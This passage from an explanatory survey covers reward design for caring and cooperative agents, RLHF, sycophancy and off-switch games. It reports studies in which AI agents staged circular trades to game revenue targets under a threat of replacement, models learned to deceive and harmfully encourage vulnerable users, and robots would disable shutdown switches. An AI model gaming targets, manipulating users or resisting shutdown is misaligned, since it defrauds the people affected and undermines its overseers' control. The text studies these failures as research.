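With a child, the choice definition can lead to neglect. A child might be able to reach 3 rooms when a stair gate is closed and 8 when it is open. A robot that counts only today's options opens the gate. A robot with γ = 0.99 also counts the options the child would lose in a fall. If a serious fall would leave the child with no options, this robot closes the gate when the daily risk of one is above 0.9 percent. At 0.5 percent it leaves the gate open, which few parents would accept, because a serious fall would then come after about 200 days on average. The definition also gives no weight to the child's pain, except where an injury reduces what the child can do.

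Heitzig and Potham describe a more cautious robot, which provides the means of self-harm only if it expects the person most probably won't use them that way. Its caution still depends on how far ahead it plans and on its model of the person.

A robot with a coupled drive and enough foresight closes the gate, since a fall would raise the child's drive. But if the child is content downstairs, the robot has no reason to open the gate again. The choice-based robot has a reason to teach the child to climb, because with γ = 0.99, a child who uses the stairs safely has a total of 3 / 0.01 = 300 bits, compared with 158 for a child who stays behind the gate.

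This is closer to Gopnik's account of care, in which a carer helps others form and pursue their own goals. But the measures cover only the pursuit of goals, because each starts from a fixed set of states or goals. A child who has no idea what to do upstairs can therefore score as highly as one who has plans.

Satisfaction is a poor guide to this kind of care. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, concludes that training for users' short-term satisfaction may encourage behaviour that weakens users over time. It found that severe cases were a small percentage of the total but still numerous, because so many people use these systems.

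A choice measure doesn't automatically prevent such dependence. If a bedridden patient can get anything by asking the robot, the patient's options include everything the robot can fetch, and learning to walk adds little to them. The robot also has a reason to stay switched on, because the patient would lose those options without it. Heitzig and Potham calculate that their robot would usually disable a button that destroys it. It would leave a pause button working unless it expected people to press either button too often or to lose too much while it was off.

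They suggest reducing dependence by making the robot plan as if there were a small chance that it would start acting at random, or even trying to reduce people's power. The robot on the ward would then gain by helping the patient to walk, since the patient could still leave the bed if the robot failed.

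## Cooperative rewards in groups of agents

Whereas care involves one agent helping another, cooperation involves several agents acting at once, each able to help or exploit the others. At every step, each of N agents chooses an action, the world changes depending on all their choices, and agent i receives its own payoff, rᵢ. If every agent trains only on its own payoff, the group can end up in a social dilemma, where each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse than if all cooperated.

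The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect, and their payoffs are as follows, with the agent's own payoff first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other agent does, defecting brings more: 5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0. Two selfish agents therefore get 1 each when they could have had 3. A designer can try to prevent this by training each agent on something other than its own payoff:

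| Design | What agent i trains on |
|---|---|
| Team reward | r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N |
| Weighted mix, for two agents | (1 − λ) × own payoff + λ × other's payoff |
| Inequity aversion | Own payoff, minus penalties for being behind or ahead of others |
| Influence reward | Own payoff, plus a bonus for changing what others do |
| Score for cooperative acts | Own payoff, plus a bonus for each act that counts as cooperative |

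### How much weight to give the other agent

The weighted mix works like the coupled drive for care, except that the other agent may learn to take advantage of it. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the other agent cooperates, cooperating gives a reward of 3 and defecting gives 5(1 − λ), so cooperating is at least as good once λ reaches 0.4. If the other agent defects, cooperating gives 5λ and defecting gives 1, so λ only has to reach 0.2. Above 0.4, an agent therefore does best to cooperate whatever the other does.

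With a weight between 0.2 and 0.4, an agent exploits cooperators and gives in to defectors. At λ = 0.3, for example, defecting against a cooperator gives 3.5 while cooperating gives 3, and cooperating with a defector gives 1.5 while defecting gives 1. Two such agents can settle into a pattern where one always gets 5 and the other gets 0, a far less equal result than two selfish agents would reach.

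A high weight on the partner's payoff leaves an agent open to exploitation. If an agent with λ = 0.5 cooperates with a selfish partner, the partner gets 5 and the agent gets 0. Training won't correct this, because the agent's reward is 2.5 for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

Making cooperation conditional limits the loss. The tit-for-tat strategy cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Over ten rounds against a constant defector, the agent with λ = 0.5 gets 0 and the defector gets 50. A tit-for-tat player gets 9 and the defector gets 14, while two tit-for-tat players get 30 each. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, built agents on similar principles for more complex games. These agents start by cooperating, try to avoid exploitation, and try to return to cooperation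 afterwards.

Language models can learn this kind of selective cooperation too. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained copies of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on several social dilemmas. Training on the players' summed payoffs produced cooperative agents. Another method, Advantage Alignment, trains an agent to account for how its actions affect its partner's later behaviour. The paper reports that, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with this method cooperated with copies of themselves and with a player that always cooperated, but defected against one that always defected.

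### A good total with bad shares

For two agents, a team reward ranks outcomes in the same order as a weight of 0.5. It ignores how the total is split between the agents. If the payoff for exploiting a cooperator were 7 instead of 5, the total would be 7 when one agent exploits the other and 6 when both cooperate, so training would favour exploitation.

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) studied two games in which five agents collect apples, each worth a reward of 1. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clear waste from a river. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and never grow back in an area that the agents have stripped bare. In both games, agents can also fine each other.

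In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained agents in these games on their own payoff plus η times the sum of the other agents' payoffs. They tried values of η from 0 to 2, and 0.85 gave the highest totals in both games. But in Cleanup, every solution with a total above 20 left at least one agent without a positive score. Some agents never received any payoff, presumably because they cleaned while others ate.

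A group can get a high total reward because one agent fails to learn. In some Harvest runs, one agent never learned to collect apples, which made it easier for the rest to harvest sustainably. Jaques and colleagues excluded these runs from their main results. They also compared agents by the total multiplied by 1 − G, where G is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. For payoffs of 7 and 0, G is 0.5 and the adjusted total is 3.5, below the 6 that two cooperators get.

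### Free riding and credit

Under a team reward, an agent that does nothing receives as much as one that does all the work. Researchers call this the lazy agent problem, and Hughes and colleagues cite it as one reason simply maximising the group's reward works badly.

Part of the problem is that the other agents' actions add noise to a shared reward. Suppose ten robots all receive 1 point for each glass of water that any of them delivers, and nine of them each independently deliver a glass half the time. The nine robots' total has a standard deviation of 1.5, which easily hides the difference of 1 that the tenth robot can make. With a hundred robots, the standard deviation is about 5, and a robot needs roughly 11 times as many trials to detect its own effect.

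An agent can also have a real incentive to do nothing when the whole team shares the reward but only the agent doing the work bears the effort. Suppose the hospital divides the point for each glass equally among the ten robots and deducts 0.2 points from the carrier for the battery charge it uses. The carrier then gets 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so each robot does better by leaving the work to the others, even though each delivery gives the team a net gain of 0.8 points.

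Counterfactual credit helps with both problems. It gives each agent the difference between the team's actual total, T, and what the total would have been without that agent's contribution:

Cᵢ = T(what everyone did) − T(the same, but with agent i idle)

If three robots deliver 4, 3 and 0 glasses, a team reward gives each of them 7, while each robot's credit is the number it delivered. The carrier in the previous example now gets 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The last term in the formula doesn't depend on what agent i does, so any action that raises the agent's credit raises the team's total by the same amount.

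The credits don't have to add up to the total. If two robots answer a call that needs only one, each gets zero, because the other would have done the job anyway. If lifting a patient takes two robots, each gets full credit for the lift.

Somebody also has to estimate what would have happened without each agent. Jaques and colleagues object that the counterfactual methods of Devlin and colleagues (2014) and Foerster and colleagues (2017) both rely on a central controller. If the comparison covers only the current step, an agent can also game it. For example, a robot could take the ward's only water jug in the morning. No other robot could then pour, so the first robot would get credit for every glass that day.

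### Envy, guilt and levelling down

Counterfactual credit makes agents work for the team but does nothing to divide the results fairly. A designer can instead penalise inequality directly. Hughes and colleagues adapted a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 to explain how people behave in economic games:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N−1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N−1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

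Both sums run over all the other agents j. The weight α scales agent i's penalty for having less than others, and β scales its penalty for having more. Hughes and colleagues compare these penalties to envy and guilt.

In the prisoner's dilemma, guilt stops an agent from exploiting others without making it accept exploitation. Against a cooperator, defecting gives 5 − 5β and cooperating gives 3, so defecting is no better once β reaches 0.4. Against a defector, cooperating gives −5α and defecting gives 1, so the agent defects. Two such agents can end up in either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and neither gains by switching alone.

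Envy can make an agent destroy what others have, which is known as levelling down. Suppose two agents have payoffs of 3 and 7, and the poorer one has an envy weight of 1. Its reward is 3 − 4 = −1. If it can spend 1 to destroy 4 of the other's payoff, the payoffs become 2 and 3:

| | Payoffs | Total | Poorer agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3, 7 | 10 | −1 |
| After | 2, 3 | 5 | 1 |

Both agents now have lower payoffs, but the poorer agent's reward has risen by 2. With these numbers, the destruction raises the poorer agent's reward whenever its envy weight is above 1/3. Guilt can also be destructive, since an agent with a guilt weight above 1 would throw away part of its own payoff when it is ahead.

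In the apple games, agents collect apples at different moments, so Hughes and colleagues compared running totals that fade over time. If a running total keeps 95 percent of its value at each step, an apple worth 1 contributes a combined 20 over all steps. A guilt weight of 0.05 is then enough to cancel the apple's value for an agent that stays ahead of everyone. They got their strongest results with an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of 0.05.

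Guilt worked best in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned the river and the group collected many apples. Envy didn't help there, because fining another agent doesn't clear any waste. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, but a single envious agent among five could prevent overharvesting by fining the others. Each fine took 1 reward from the agent imposing it and 50 from its target, so the group lost a lot of reward.

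When the researchers delayed the penalties, the benefits disappeared, which suggests that the penalties work largely by giving immediate feedback about actions whose harm comes much later.

A smaller game tested levelling down in isolation. Two agents were in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other, and the poorer agent could press a button that removed all the richer agent's remaining apples. Pressing it brought the poorer agent no apples, so selfish agents had no reason to do it, but envious agents pressed it anyway.

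Hughes and colleagues also report that their guilty agents were easy to exploit. In Cleanup, groups succeeded only when a large proportion of their agents were guilty, because a few guilty agents could not sustain cooperation among free riders.

### Rewarding influence

Inequity aversion requires every agent to observe the others' payoffs. Jaques and colleagues avoided this by rewarding agents for influencing what others do. Agent k's bonus is

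cₖ = Σ D_KL( p(aⱼ | aₖ, s) ‖ p(aⱼ | s) )

where the sum runs over the other agents j. The first probability is for agent j's action given what agent k actually did in state s, and the second averages over everything agent k might have done. D_KL measures how far apart the two are.

Suppose one robot leaves the charger free half the time and blocks it the other half, and a second robot docks when the charger is free and waits otherwise. An observer who doesn't know the first robot's action would give the second a 50 percent chance of docking and a 50 percent chance of waiting. An observer who knows the action can predict with certainty which the second robot will do, so the influence is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit in both cases. The first robot therefore gets the same bonus for blocking the charger as for leaving it free. If it always left the charger free, it would get no bonus because, as with effective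 empowerment, a choice that never varies earns nothing.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that this reward doesn't depend on whether the influence benefits anyone. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that agents may be able to influence others without cooperating, but in their tests the effect was mostly good. In one test, an agent could start eating from an endless supply of apples right away or first release another agent from a box. A selfish agent never opened the box, while an agent with the influence reward opened it in 88 percent of runs.

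The apple games gave mixed results. The table shows the group's total at the end of training, with the figures for inequity aversion taken from the earlier work:

| Training reward | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, using a learned model of the others | 392 | 588 |

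All three influence rewards beat selfish training, but none beat inequity aversion in both games. The influence results also come from the best settings the researchers found, with five runs per setting.

Some of the influence came from sharing useful information. In Cleanup, one agent learned to move only when there were apples to collect, so others could tell from its movements whether apples had appeared out of their sight. In the version with messages, the part of each agent that chose its actions trained only on that agent's own payoff, so it could ignore messages that didn't help. Agents that were influenced more often tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. The researchers caution that this link may depend on repeated contact, since an agent that misled others would lose its influence over time but might profit from a single meeting.

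### Moral rewards for language models

Language models have social tendencies even before anyone trains them on such games. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) found that models in a social dilemma fell into two types, one more selfish and one more altruistic, and that this split remained when the prompts changed.

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, tried to change such tendencies with explicit moral rewards. They trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt called the choices "action1" and "action2" and never named the game. The researchers compared four rewards, with five runs of each:

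| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Selfish | Own payoff |
| Norm | −3 for defecting against a player who cooperated in the last round, otherwise 0 |
| Summed payoffs | Own payoff + other's payoff |
| Selfish plus norm | Own payoff, with the same penalty of 3 |

In this game, defecting always brings 1 point more than cooperating, so any penalty above 1 is enough to enforce the norm. Against a tit-for-tat player, the models trained with the norm learned to obey it almost always. Those trained only on the norm also developed a general tendency to cooperate, although their reward didn't favour cooperating with a defector. Training on summed payoffs led to mutual cooperation.

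The selfish models learned to defect, even though constant defection against tit-for-tat earns about 1 point per round and constant cooperation earns 3. The training probably credited each answer only with the payoff from that round, so the models didn't learn that defecting would lower their later payoffs.

The researchers then tested the models on four other games, with new names for the actions. The models trained on the norm still obeyed it. The models trained on summed payoffs cooperated almost always, even in a game where the joint payoff was higher if they defected. During training, cooperating had also maximised the joint payoff, and the models learned to cooperate. This looks like another case of goal misgeneralization.

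When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", the models' behaviour changed, which suggests that they had partly learned to prefer particular words. *MoralReason* (2025) argues that the training and test games were too similar to show that the models had learned a general principle, and proposes training models' moral reasoning as well as their choices.

The norm is more practical than a summed reward because an agent only needs to remember the other player's last move, while a summed reward requires the other player's payoff or a good estimate of it. Unlike unconditional cooperation, the norm also lets an agent defend itself. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites earlier studies in which ethical constraints encouraged models to cooperate but could make them easier for selfish agents to exploit.

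### Staged cooperation

Unlike a penalty for breaking a norm, a bonus for each cooperative act gives an agent a reason to repeat the act even when it isn't needed. Suppose the hospital gives two robots a point each time one hands the charger to the other, and each handover loses them 0.2 points in charging time. They earn 1.6 points a day if they swap only when a battery is low, which happens twice a day, but 80 if they swap a hundred times. The same fault made a robot drain its battery in order to recharge it.

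Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026) observed staged transactions between language models in *CoffeeBench*. The scheme was similar, although the models were scored on revenue rather than cooperation, and the score came from a prompt rather than training. Six agents ran two farms, two coffee roasters and two retailers in a simulated market. In ordinary 90-day runs, none of the models under test traded with its rival roaster or sent it a message.

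The researchers then gave both roasters a target of $20,000 in revenue within 30 days. In the prompt, they threatened to replace a roaster that missed the target, and they let the agent choose its methods. GPT-6 Astra, a leading model from OpenAI, ran one roaster. In one run where it also ran the rival, each roaster sold the other 30 kg of roasted coffee at $1,000 per kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each booked $30,000 in revenue, although the two sales cancelled out.

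Changing the target to $8,000 of net income did not stop the scheme. In one run, the roasters sold each other a kilogram of green coffee for $12,000. Each sale counted as profit, while each purchase stayed on the books as stock worth $12,000. The researchers then added a revaluation at the end of the run, which wrote unsold stock down to recent market prices. The table shows how many of three runs included a circular trade at an inflated price:

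| Model running the rival roaster | Revenue target | Income target, no revaluation | Income target, with revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three runs are too few to estimate rates reliably, but they show that the scheme depended on the partner as well as the model proposing it. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had the same target, refused because the trade would have had no economic substance. A score for accepting a partner's proposals would have penalized that refusal.

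A better measure made the fraud less profitable. The inflated trades stopped when Sugiura and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt that either warned of an audit or prohibited fraud. The agents then pursued the target by legitimate means, such as selling below cost.

### Cooperation at outsiders' expense

Agents can also cooperate well with each other while harming everyone else. In the story behind the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects cooperate by keeping silent, and the victims of their crime have no say in the game. Suppose each act of cooperation costs an outsider 4 points:

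| Players' choices | Players' total | Outsider's loss | Total for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| One cooperates | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Both defect | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A team reward for the two players favours the outcome that is worst overall. Inequity aversion doesn't help, because the players have equal payoffs and the formula leaves out the outsider. Counterfactual credit makes the problem worse if it helps the players raise their own total more efficiently.

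The coffee roasters harmed outsiders in this way. After one pair traded green coffee at $12,000 per kilogram, one of the two roasters turned down orders from both retailers because filling the orders would have meant roasting the overpriced coffee first. In the runs with revaluation, the two GPT-6 Astra agents stopped selling specialty coffee to retailers before the end, which affected the market price used for the revaluation. They then sold their specialty stock to each other at the highest price the rules allowed.

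A designer can include outsiders' losses in the team reward, but giving them a small weight may not change the team's best choice. In the example, mutual defection becomes the best choice only when the weight on the outsider's loss is more than three-quarters of the weight on the players' payoffs. Someone also has to identify the outsiders and measure their losses.

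## Rewards learned from people, and how they compare

Every reward in the earlier sections depends on a designer who writes down what counts, whether that is a set point, a coupling weight or an outsider's loss. Designers often get this wrong even for familiar tasks. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* describes a check of nine published reward functions for self-driving cars. Seven gave a higher total to a car that crashed halfway to its destination than to one that stayed parked. For example, if the reward is 1 for each stretch of progress and −1 for a crash, a car that crashes after four stretches earns 3, while a parked car earns 0.

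Reward learning infers the reward function from people's behaviour, choices or ratings instead. The designer no longer has to state what people want, but has to assume how people's actions relate to it. If that assumption is wrong, the learned reward will be wrong too.

### Learning from what people do

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. In the Bayesian version, the designer lists possible reward functions, each labelled by a parameter θ, and gives each a starting probability, called the prior. The designer also assumes how a person with each reward function would act. After each observed action, the program updates the probabilities:

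P(θ | action) ∝ P(action | θ) × P(θ)

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses the common assumption that a person takes the best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise acts at random. Suppose a ward robot assigns a 50 percent probability to each of two hydration targets for a patient, 60 and 70. If ε = 0.1 and a nurse can either give or withhold water, the robot expects the nurse to choose correctly 95 percent of the time. The patient is at 65, and the nurse withholds water. This is correct if the target is 60 but a mistake if it is 70, so the probability of 60 rises to 95 percent. If the nurse does the same again, it rises to 99.7 percent.

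The robot then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. But if the nurse withheld the water only because the jug was empty, the robot now assigns a high probability to the wrong target. Behaviour is also always consistent with more than one reward function. For example, a function that gives zero for everything makes all actions equally good, so it fits anything the nurse does.

### Learning from comparisons

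People can often recognise a good answer they could not have written. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training language models, makes use of this. A model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices and train a second network, the reward model, to score answers in a way that predicts which one people will pick. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

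The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. If R(A) and R(B) are the rewards for two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

If two options have equal rewards, the predicted probability that a person chooses either one is 50 percent. The probability of choosing the option with the higher reward is 73 percent if the rewards differ by 1, and 88 percent if they differ by 2. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

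The formula depends only on differences, so adding 5 to every reward changes none of its predictions, but it may still change what an agent does. Knox points out that adding a constant to the reward at every step is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if all runs last equally long. If people compare only clips of equal length, their choices can't determine whether a robot should gain or lose by ending its run early. The logarithmic drive had the same problem, since a change of units could turn a penalty into a reward.

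Optimisation can also turn a slight bias into a constant habit. Suppose raters choose an answer that agrees with the user over a correct one 60 percent of the time. The reward model learns to score the agreeing answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A language model that simply maximises this reward will agree every time. Developers usually limit how far training can move the model from its starting point, which weakens the effect.

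### When approval stands in for welfare

A sycophantic language model agrees with users or flatters them at the expense of accuracy. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models by adding a user's answer, right or wrong, to a question and recording which response each model scored highest. All five showed significant sycophancy, though the four newer ones did much better than the oldest.

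*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces sycophancy to raters' comparisons of answers. If raters favour answers that accept their premises, the reward model scores agreement more highly, and further training amplifies it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites work by Shapira and Benade showing that whether RLHF increases or reduces sycophancy depends on the bias in the comparisons.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

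A small invented example shows how an added reward can do this. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w, the totals are

0.8 + 0.5w for the honest answer
0.6 + 0.9w for the flattering answer

Flattery wins once w is above 0.5. This is a misweighting error, since both signals measure something useful.

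OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Its other tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because of the positive signals from users. Those signals were poor evidence, because a model trained to win approval will also win it in a trial. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. A rating given straight after a conversation can't record harm that appears a month later. A robot with a short horizon similarly fails to account for the later harm of letting a patient stay in bed.

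### Learning to manipulate the people who give ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is a small model that had already had safety training.

| Situation | What the simulated users rated highly | What the model learned |
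|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket with a broken tool | Hearing nothing about the error | To say the booking had worked, or to discourage the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | Conversations after a choice that felt good at first | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

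In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some users vulnerable, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

This can be easy to miss in average ratings. Suppose 2 percent of users are vulnerable. Every ordinary user gives safe replies a thumbs-up, but only 30 percent of vulnerable users do. Harmful replies get a thumbs-up from every vulnerable user and nobody else. A model that gives everyone safe replies earns 98.6 percent approval. A model that gives harmful replies only to vulnerable users earns 100 percent, just 1.4 points more.

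Attempts to fix the harmful behaviour worked poorly. Adding safety data, even as 75 percent of the training data, had little effect on this behaviour in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. When another language model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. The models' written reasoning nearly always cited the user's well-being to justify harmful replies, so stated concern for someone's welfare is weak evidence of care.

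All the users were simulated, and the descriptions of vulnerable users originally hinted that they were gullible. Williams and colleagues report that the result held without this hint. They also cite a 2024 study in which Wen and colleagues used human raters and found that RLHF taught models to mislead them about factual and coding questions. Paid raters are harder to target individually, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate it.

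Removing bad examples from the training data may not be enough. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) studied preference data generated by pairs of teacher models. The ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates correlated strongly with the sycophancy of the student trained on their data, although none of the examples was explicitly sycophantic. Filtering reduced the effect only when it removed a large part of the data.

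Another way to reduce sycophancy is to change the model directly. Attention heads are components that move information between parts of a text. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found heads through which a user's stated opinion biases the answer. Disabling them greatly reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact. But a different set of heads made models abandon correct answers when a user only asked, "Are you sure?", so disabling the first set may not fix this second problem.

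### Mistaking means for ends

A learned reward can also be wrong when raters are honest and well informed. Suppose a nurse compares two short clips of a patient after an operation. One shows the patient standing beside the bed in pain, and the other shows the patient lying comfortably. The nurse prefers the first because standing leads to walking. A reward model that treats this choice as a judgment of only what the clips show learns that standing in pain is good in itself.

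In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that this can happen however much data there is. In their model, people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of what they expect to follow. The standard method assumes people judge only the rewards in the clip. If people compare single steps from the same starting point, and the comparisons connect all the states, the method learns each state's long-term value instead of its reward. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two.

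The researchers use a world with three states to show how much damage this can do. With numbers chosen for illustration, an agent waits in an ordinary state and has a 1 percent chance at each step of moving to an intermediate stage. That stage has a reward of −1 but leads to a goal worth 20, after which the agent returns to the ordinary state. One round takes 102 steps on average. The agent can also stay at the intermediate stage forever. Now suppose the learned reward for that stage is +1 instead of −1:

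| Policy | Average true reward | Average learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go on to the goal each time | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Stay at the intermediate stage | −1 | 1 |

The trained agent stays at the intermediate stage, which is the worst possible policy. Any learned reward above about 0.2 for that stage has the same effect, even though the goal is worth 100 times as much. This happens because the agent can reach the goal only rarely but can collect the intermediate reward at every step. Rewarding the increase in value from one step to the next would avoid this, because the agent would get nothing for staying put.

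Marklund and colleagues apply the idea to a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. An AI therapist that had learned to value the first minute might repeat it forever, because a cured patient would leave and bring no more reward. Nobody has observed this in a real system. The closest evidence the researchers give is a 2018 study in which an agent with a learned reward played the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and stayed at the top of a ladder instead of going on to finish the level.

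### Assistance games and the off switch

In RLHF, the person supplies judgements and the model is trained to score well on them. In an assistance game, the person is a second player who shares one reward function with the robot, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the person's and robot's actions, and θ describes what the person wants, which only the person knows. The two policies together should maximise the expected return, averaged over the possible values of θ. The robot starts with a prior over θ and updates it from the person's actions, as in inverse reinforcement learning. However, it has to act while still uncertain, so it can gain by asking a question or choosing an action that is acceptable under several values of θ. The person can also act in ways that teach the robot. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that assistance games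 remove the incentive to deceive, because the robot's reward depends on what the person really wants and not on a rating.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used the same idea to explain when a robot would let someone switch it off. Suppose the robot is considering an action worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If the robot simply acts, the expected value is

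0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it announces its plan and waits, a person who knows what the action is worth will allow it when it is worth +10 and press the switch when it is worth −20. The expected value is then

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot therefore gains 6 by leaving the switch working, because the person's decision provides information that the robot doesn't have.

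This result depends on several assumptions. The person has to know what the action is worth and choose accordingly, and waiting for that choice must have no downside. The robot's prior has to include the possibility that the action is harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the robot can learn what the person wants only from their decision about the switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

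The case for waiting weakens as the robot becomes more confident or the person less reliable. The last column of this table shows how often the person can choose wrongly before the robot does better without them:

| Probability that the action is worth +10 | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
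| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

Above that rate, the robot in the first row switches itself off, while the others go ahead with the action. Going ahead can be right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. They also show that making a robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem, because a robot that is less confident than it should be is less useful.

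Adults can be poor judges too. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, had 210 people supervise an AI worker that placed puzzle pieces. When people saw only its default messages, they accepted 78 percent of its wrong placements and couldn't tell right ones from wrong ones. If a person allowed 78 percent of both good and bad actions, waiting in the off-switch example would be worth 0.78 × (−2) = −1.56, which is worse than switching off. Supervising a puzzle task is different from supervising a robot on a ward, but the result shows that a person's approval carries little information if the robot doesn't make clear what it is unsure about.

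### Starting from a wrong prior

The off switch matters most when the designers have made a mistake, but the mistake may be in the beliefs that are meant to make the robot defer. Suppose a robot's prior allows an action to be worth only +5 or +10, when it is really worth −20. If the person reaches for the switch, the robot can't conclude that the action is harmful, because its prior gives that possibility zero probability. It concludes that the person is making an error, so by its own calculation it does better to disable the switch.

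Carey works through a similar case with a programming error. A risky action is worth 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error and calculates 2 or 54 for the risky action. It takes that action whatever the person orders, because both figures are higher than 1. In 5 percent of all cases this causes a loss of 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since the person can never gain more than 2, they would be better off without the robot. An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot calculates that shutdown is worth 0, less than the risky action.

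Hard-wiring the robot to obey the switch helps, because the person can order the safe action and shut down any robot that ignores the order, which gives an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if a faulty robot can avoid the situation in which the switch works, it will. Making the reward for shutdown equal to the expected reward for continuing makes the robot indifferent between them, but then even a tiny reward for avoiding the switch would change its choice.

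Carey objects that the off-switch game requires designers to get the prior and the form of the reward function right, and that designers who could do so would have little need for an off switch. He doesn't dispute the game's mathematics. He analyses only the sign error in detail, but says that, with trivial changes, a wrong prior leads to the same problems. The remaining remedy within the theory is a prior broad enough to include everything that could matter, but he considers calculations over such a prior intractable.

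*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers a class of environments with a shutdown action and a way for the agent to rewrite its own reward. It presents a proof that no single reward function can make an agent meet all five standard criteria for accepting correction in every such environment. It proposes ranking separate rewards lexicographically, with safety first, but someone still has to define the safety rewards correctly.

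### How far assistance games have scaled

Early experiments with assistance games used small grids and fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues moved to the building game Minecraft, where a person has a blueprint for a house and an assistant has to help without seeing it. There are more than 10^400 possible blueprints. The person and the assistant both gain 1 point of reward each time either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose 1 each time either does so incorrectly.

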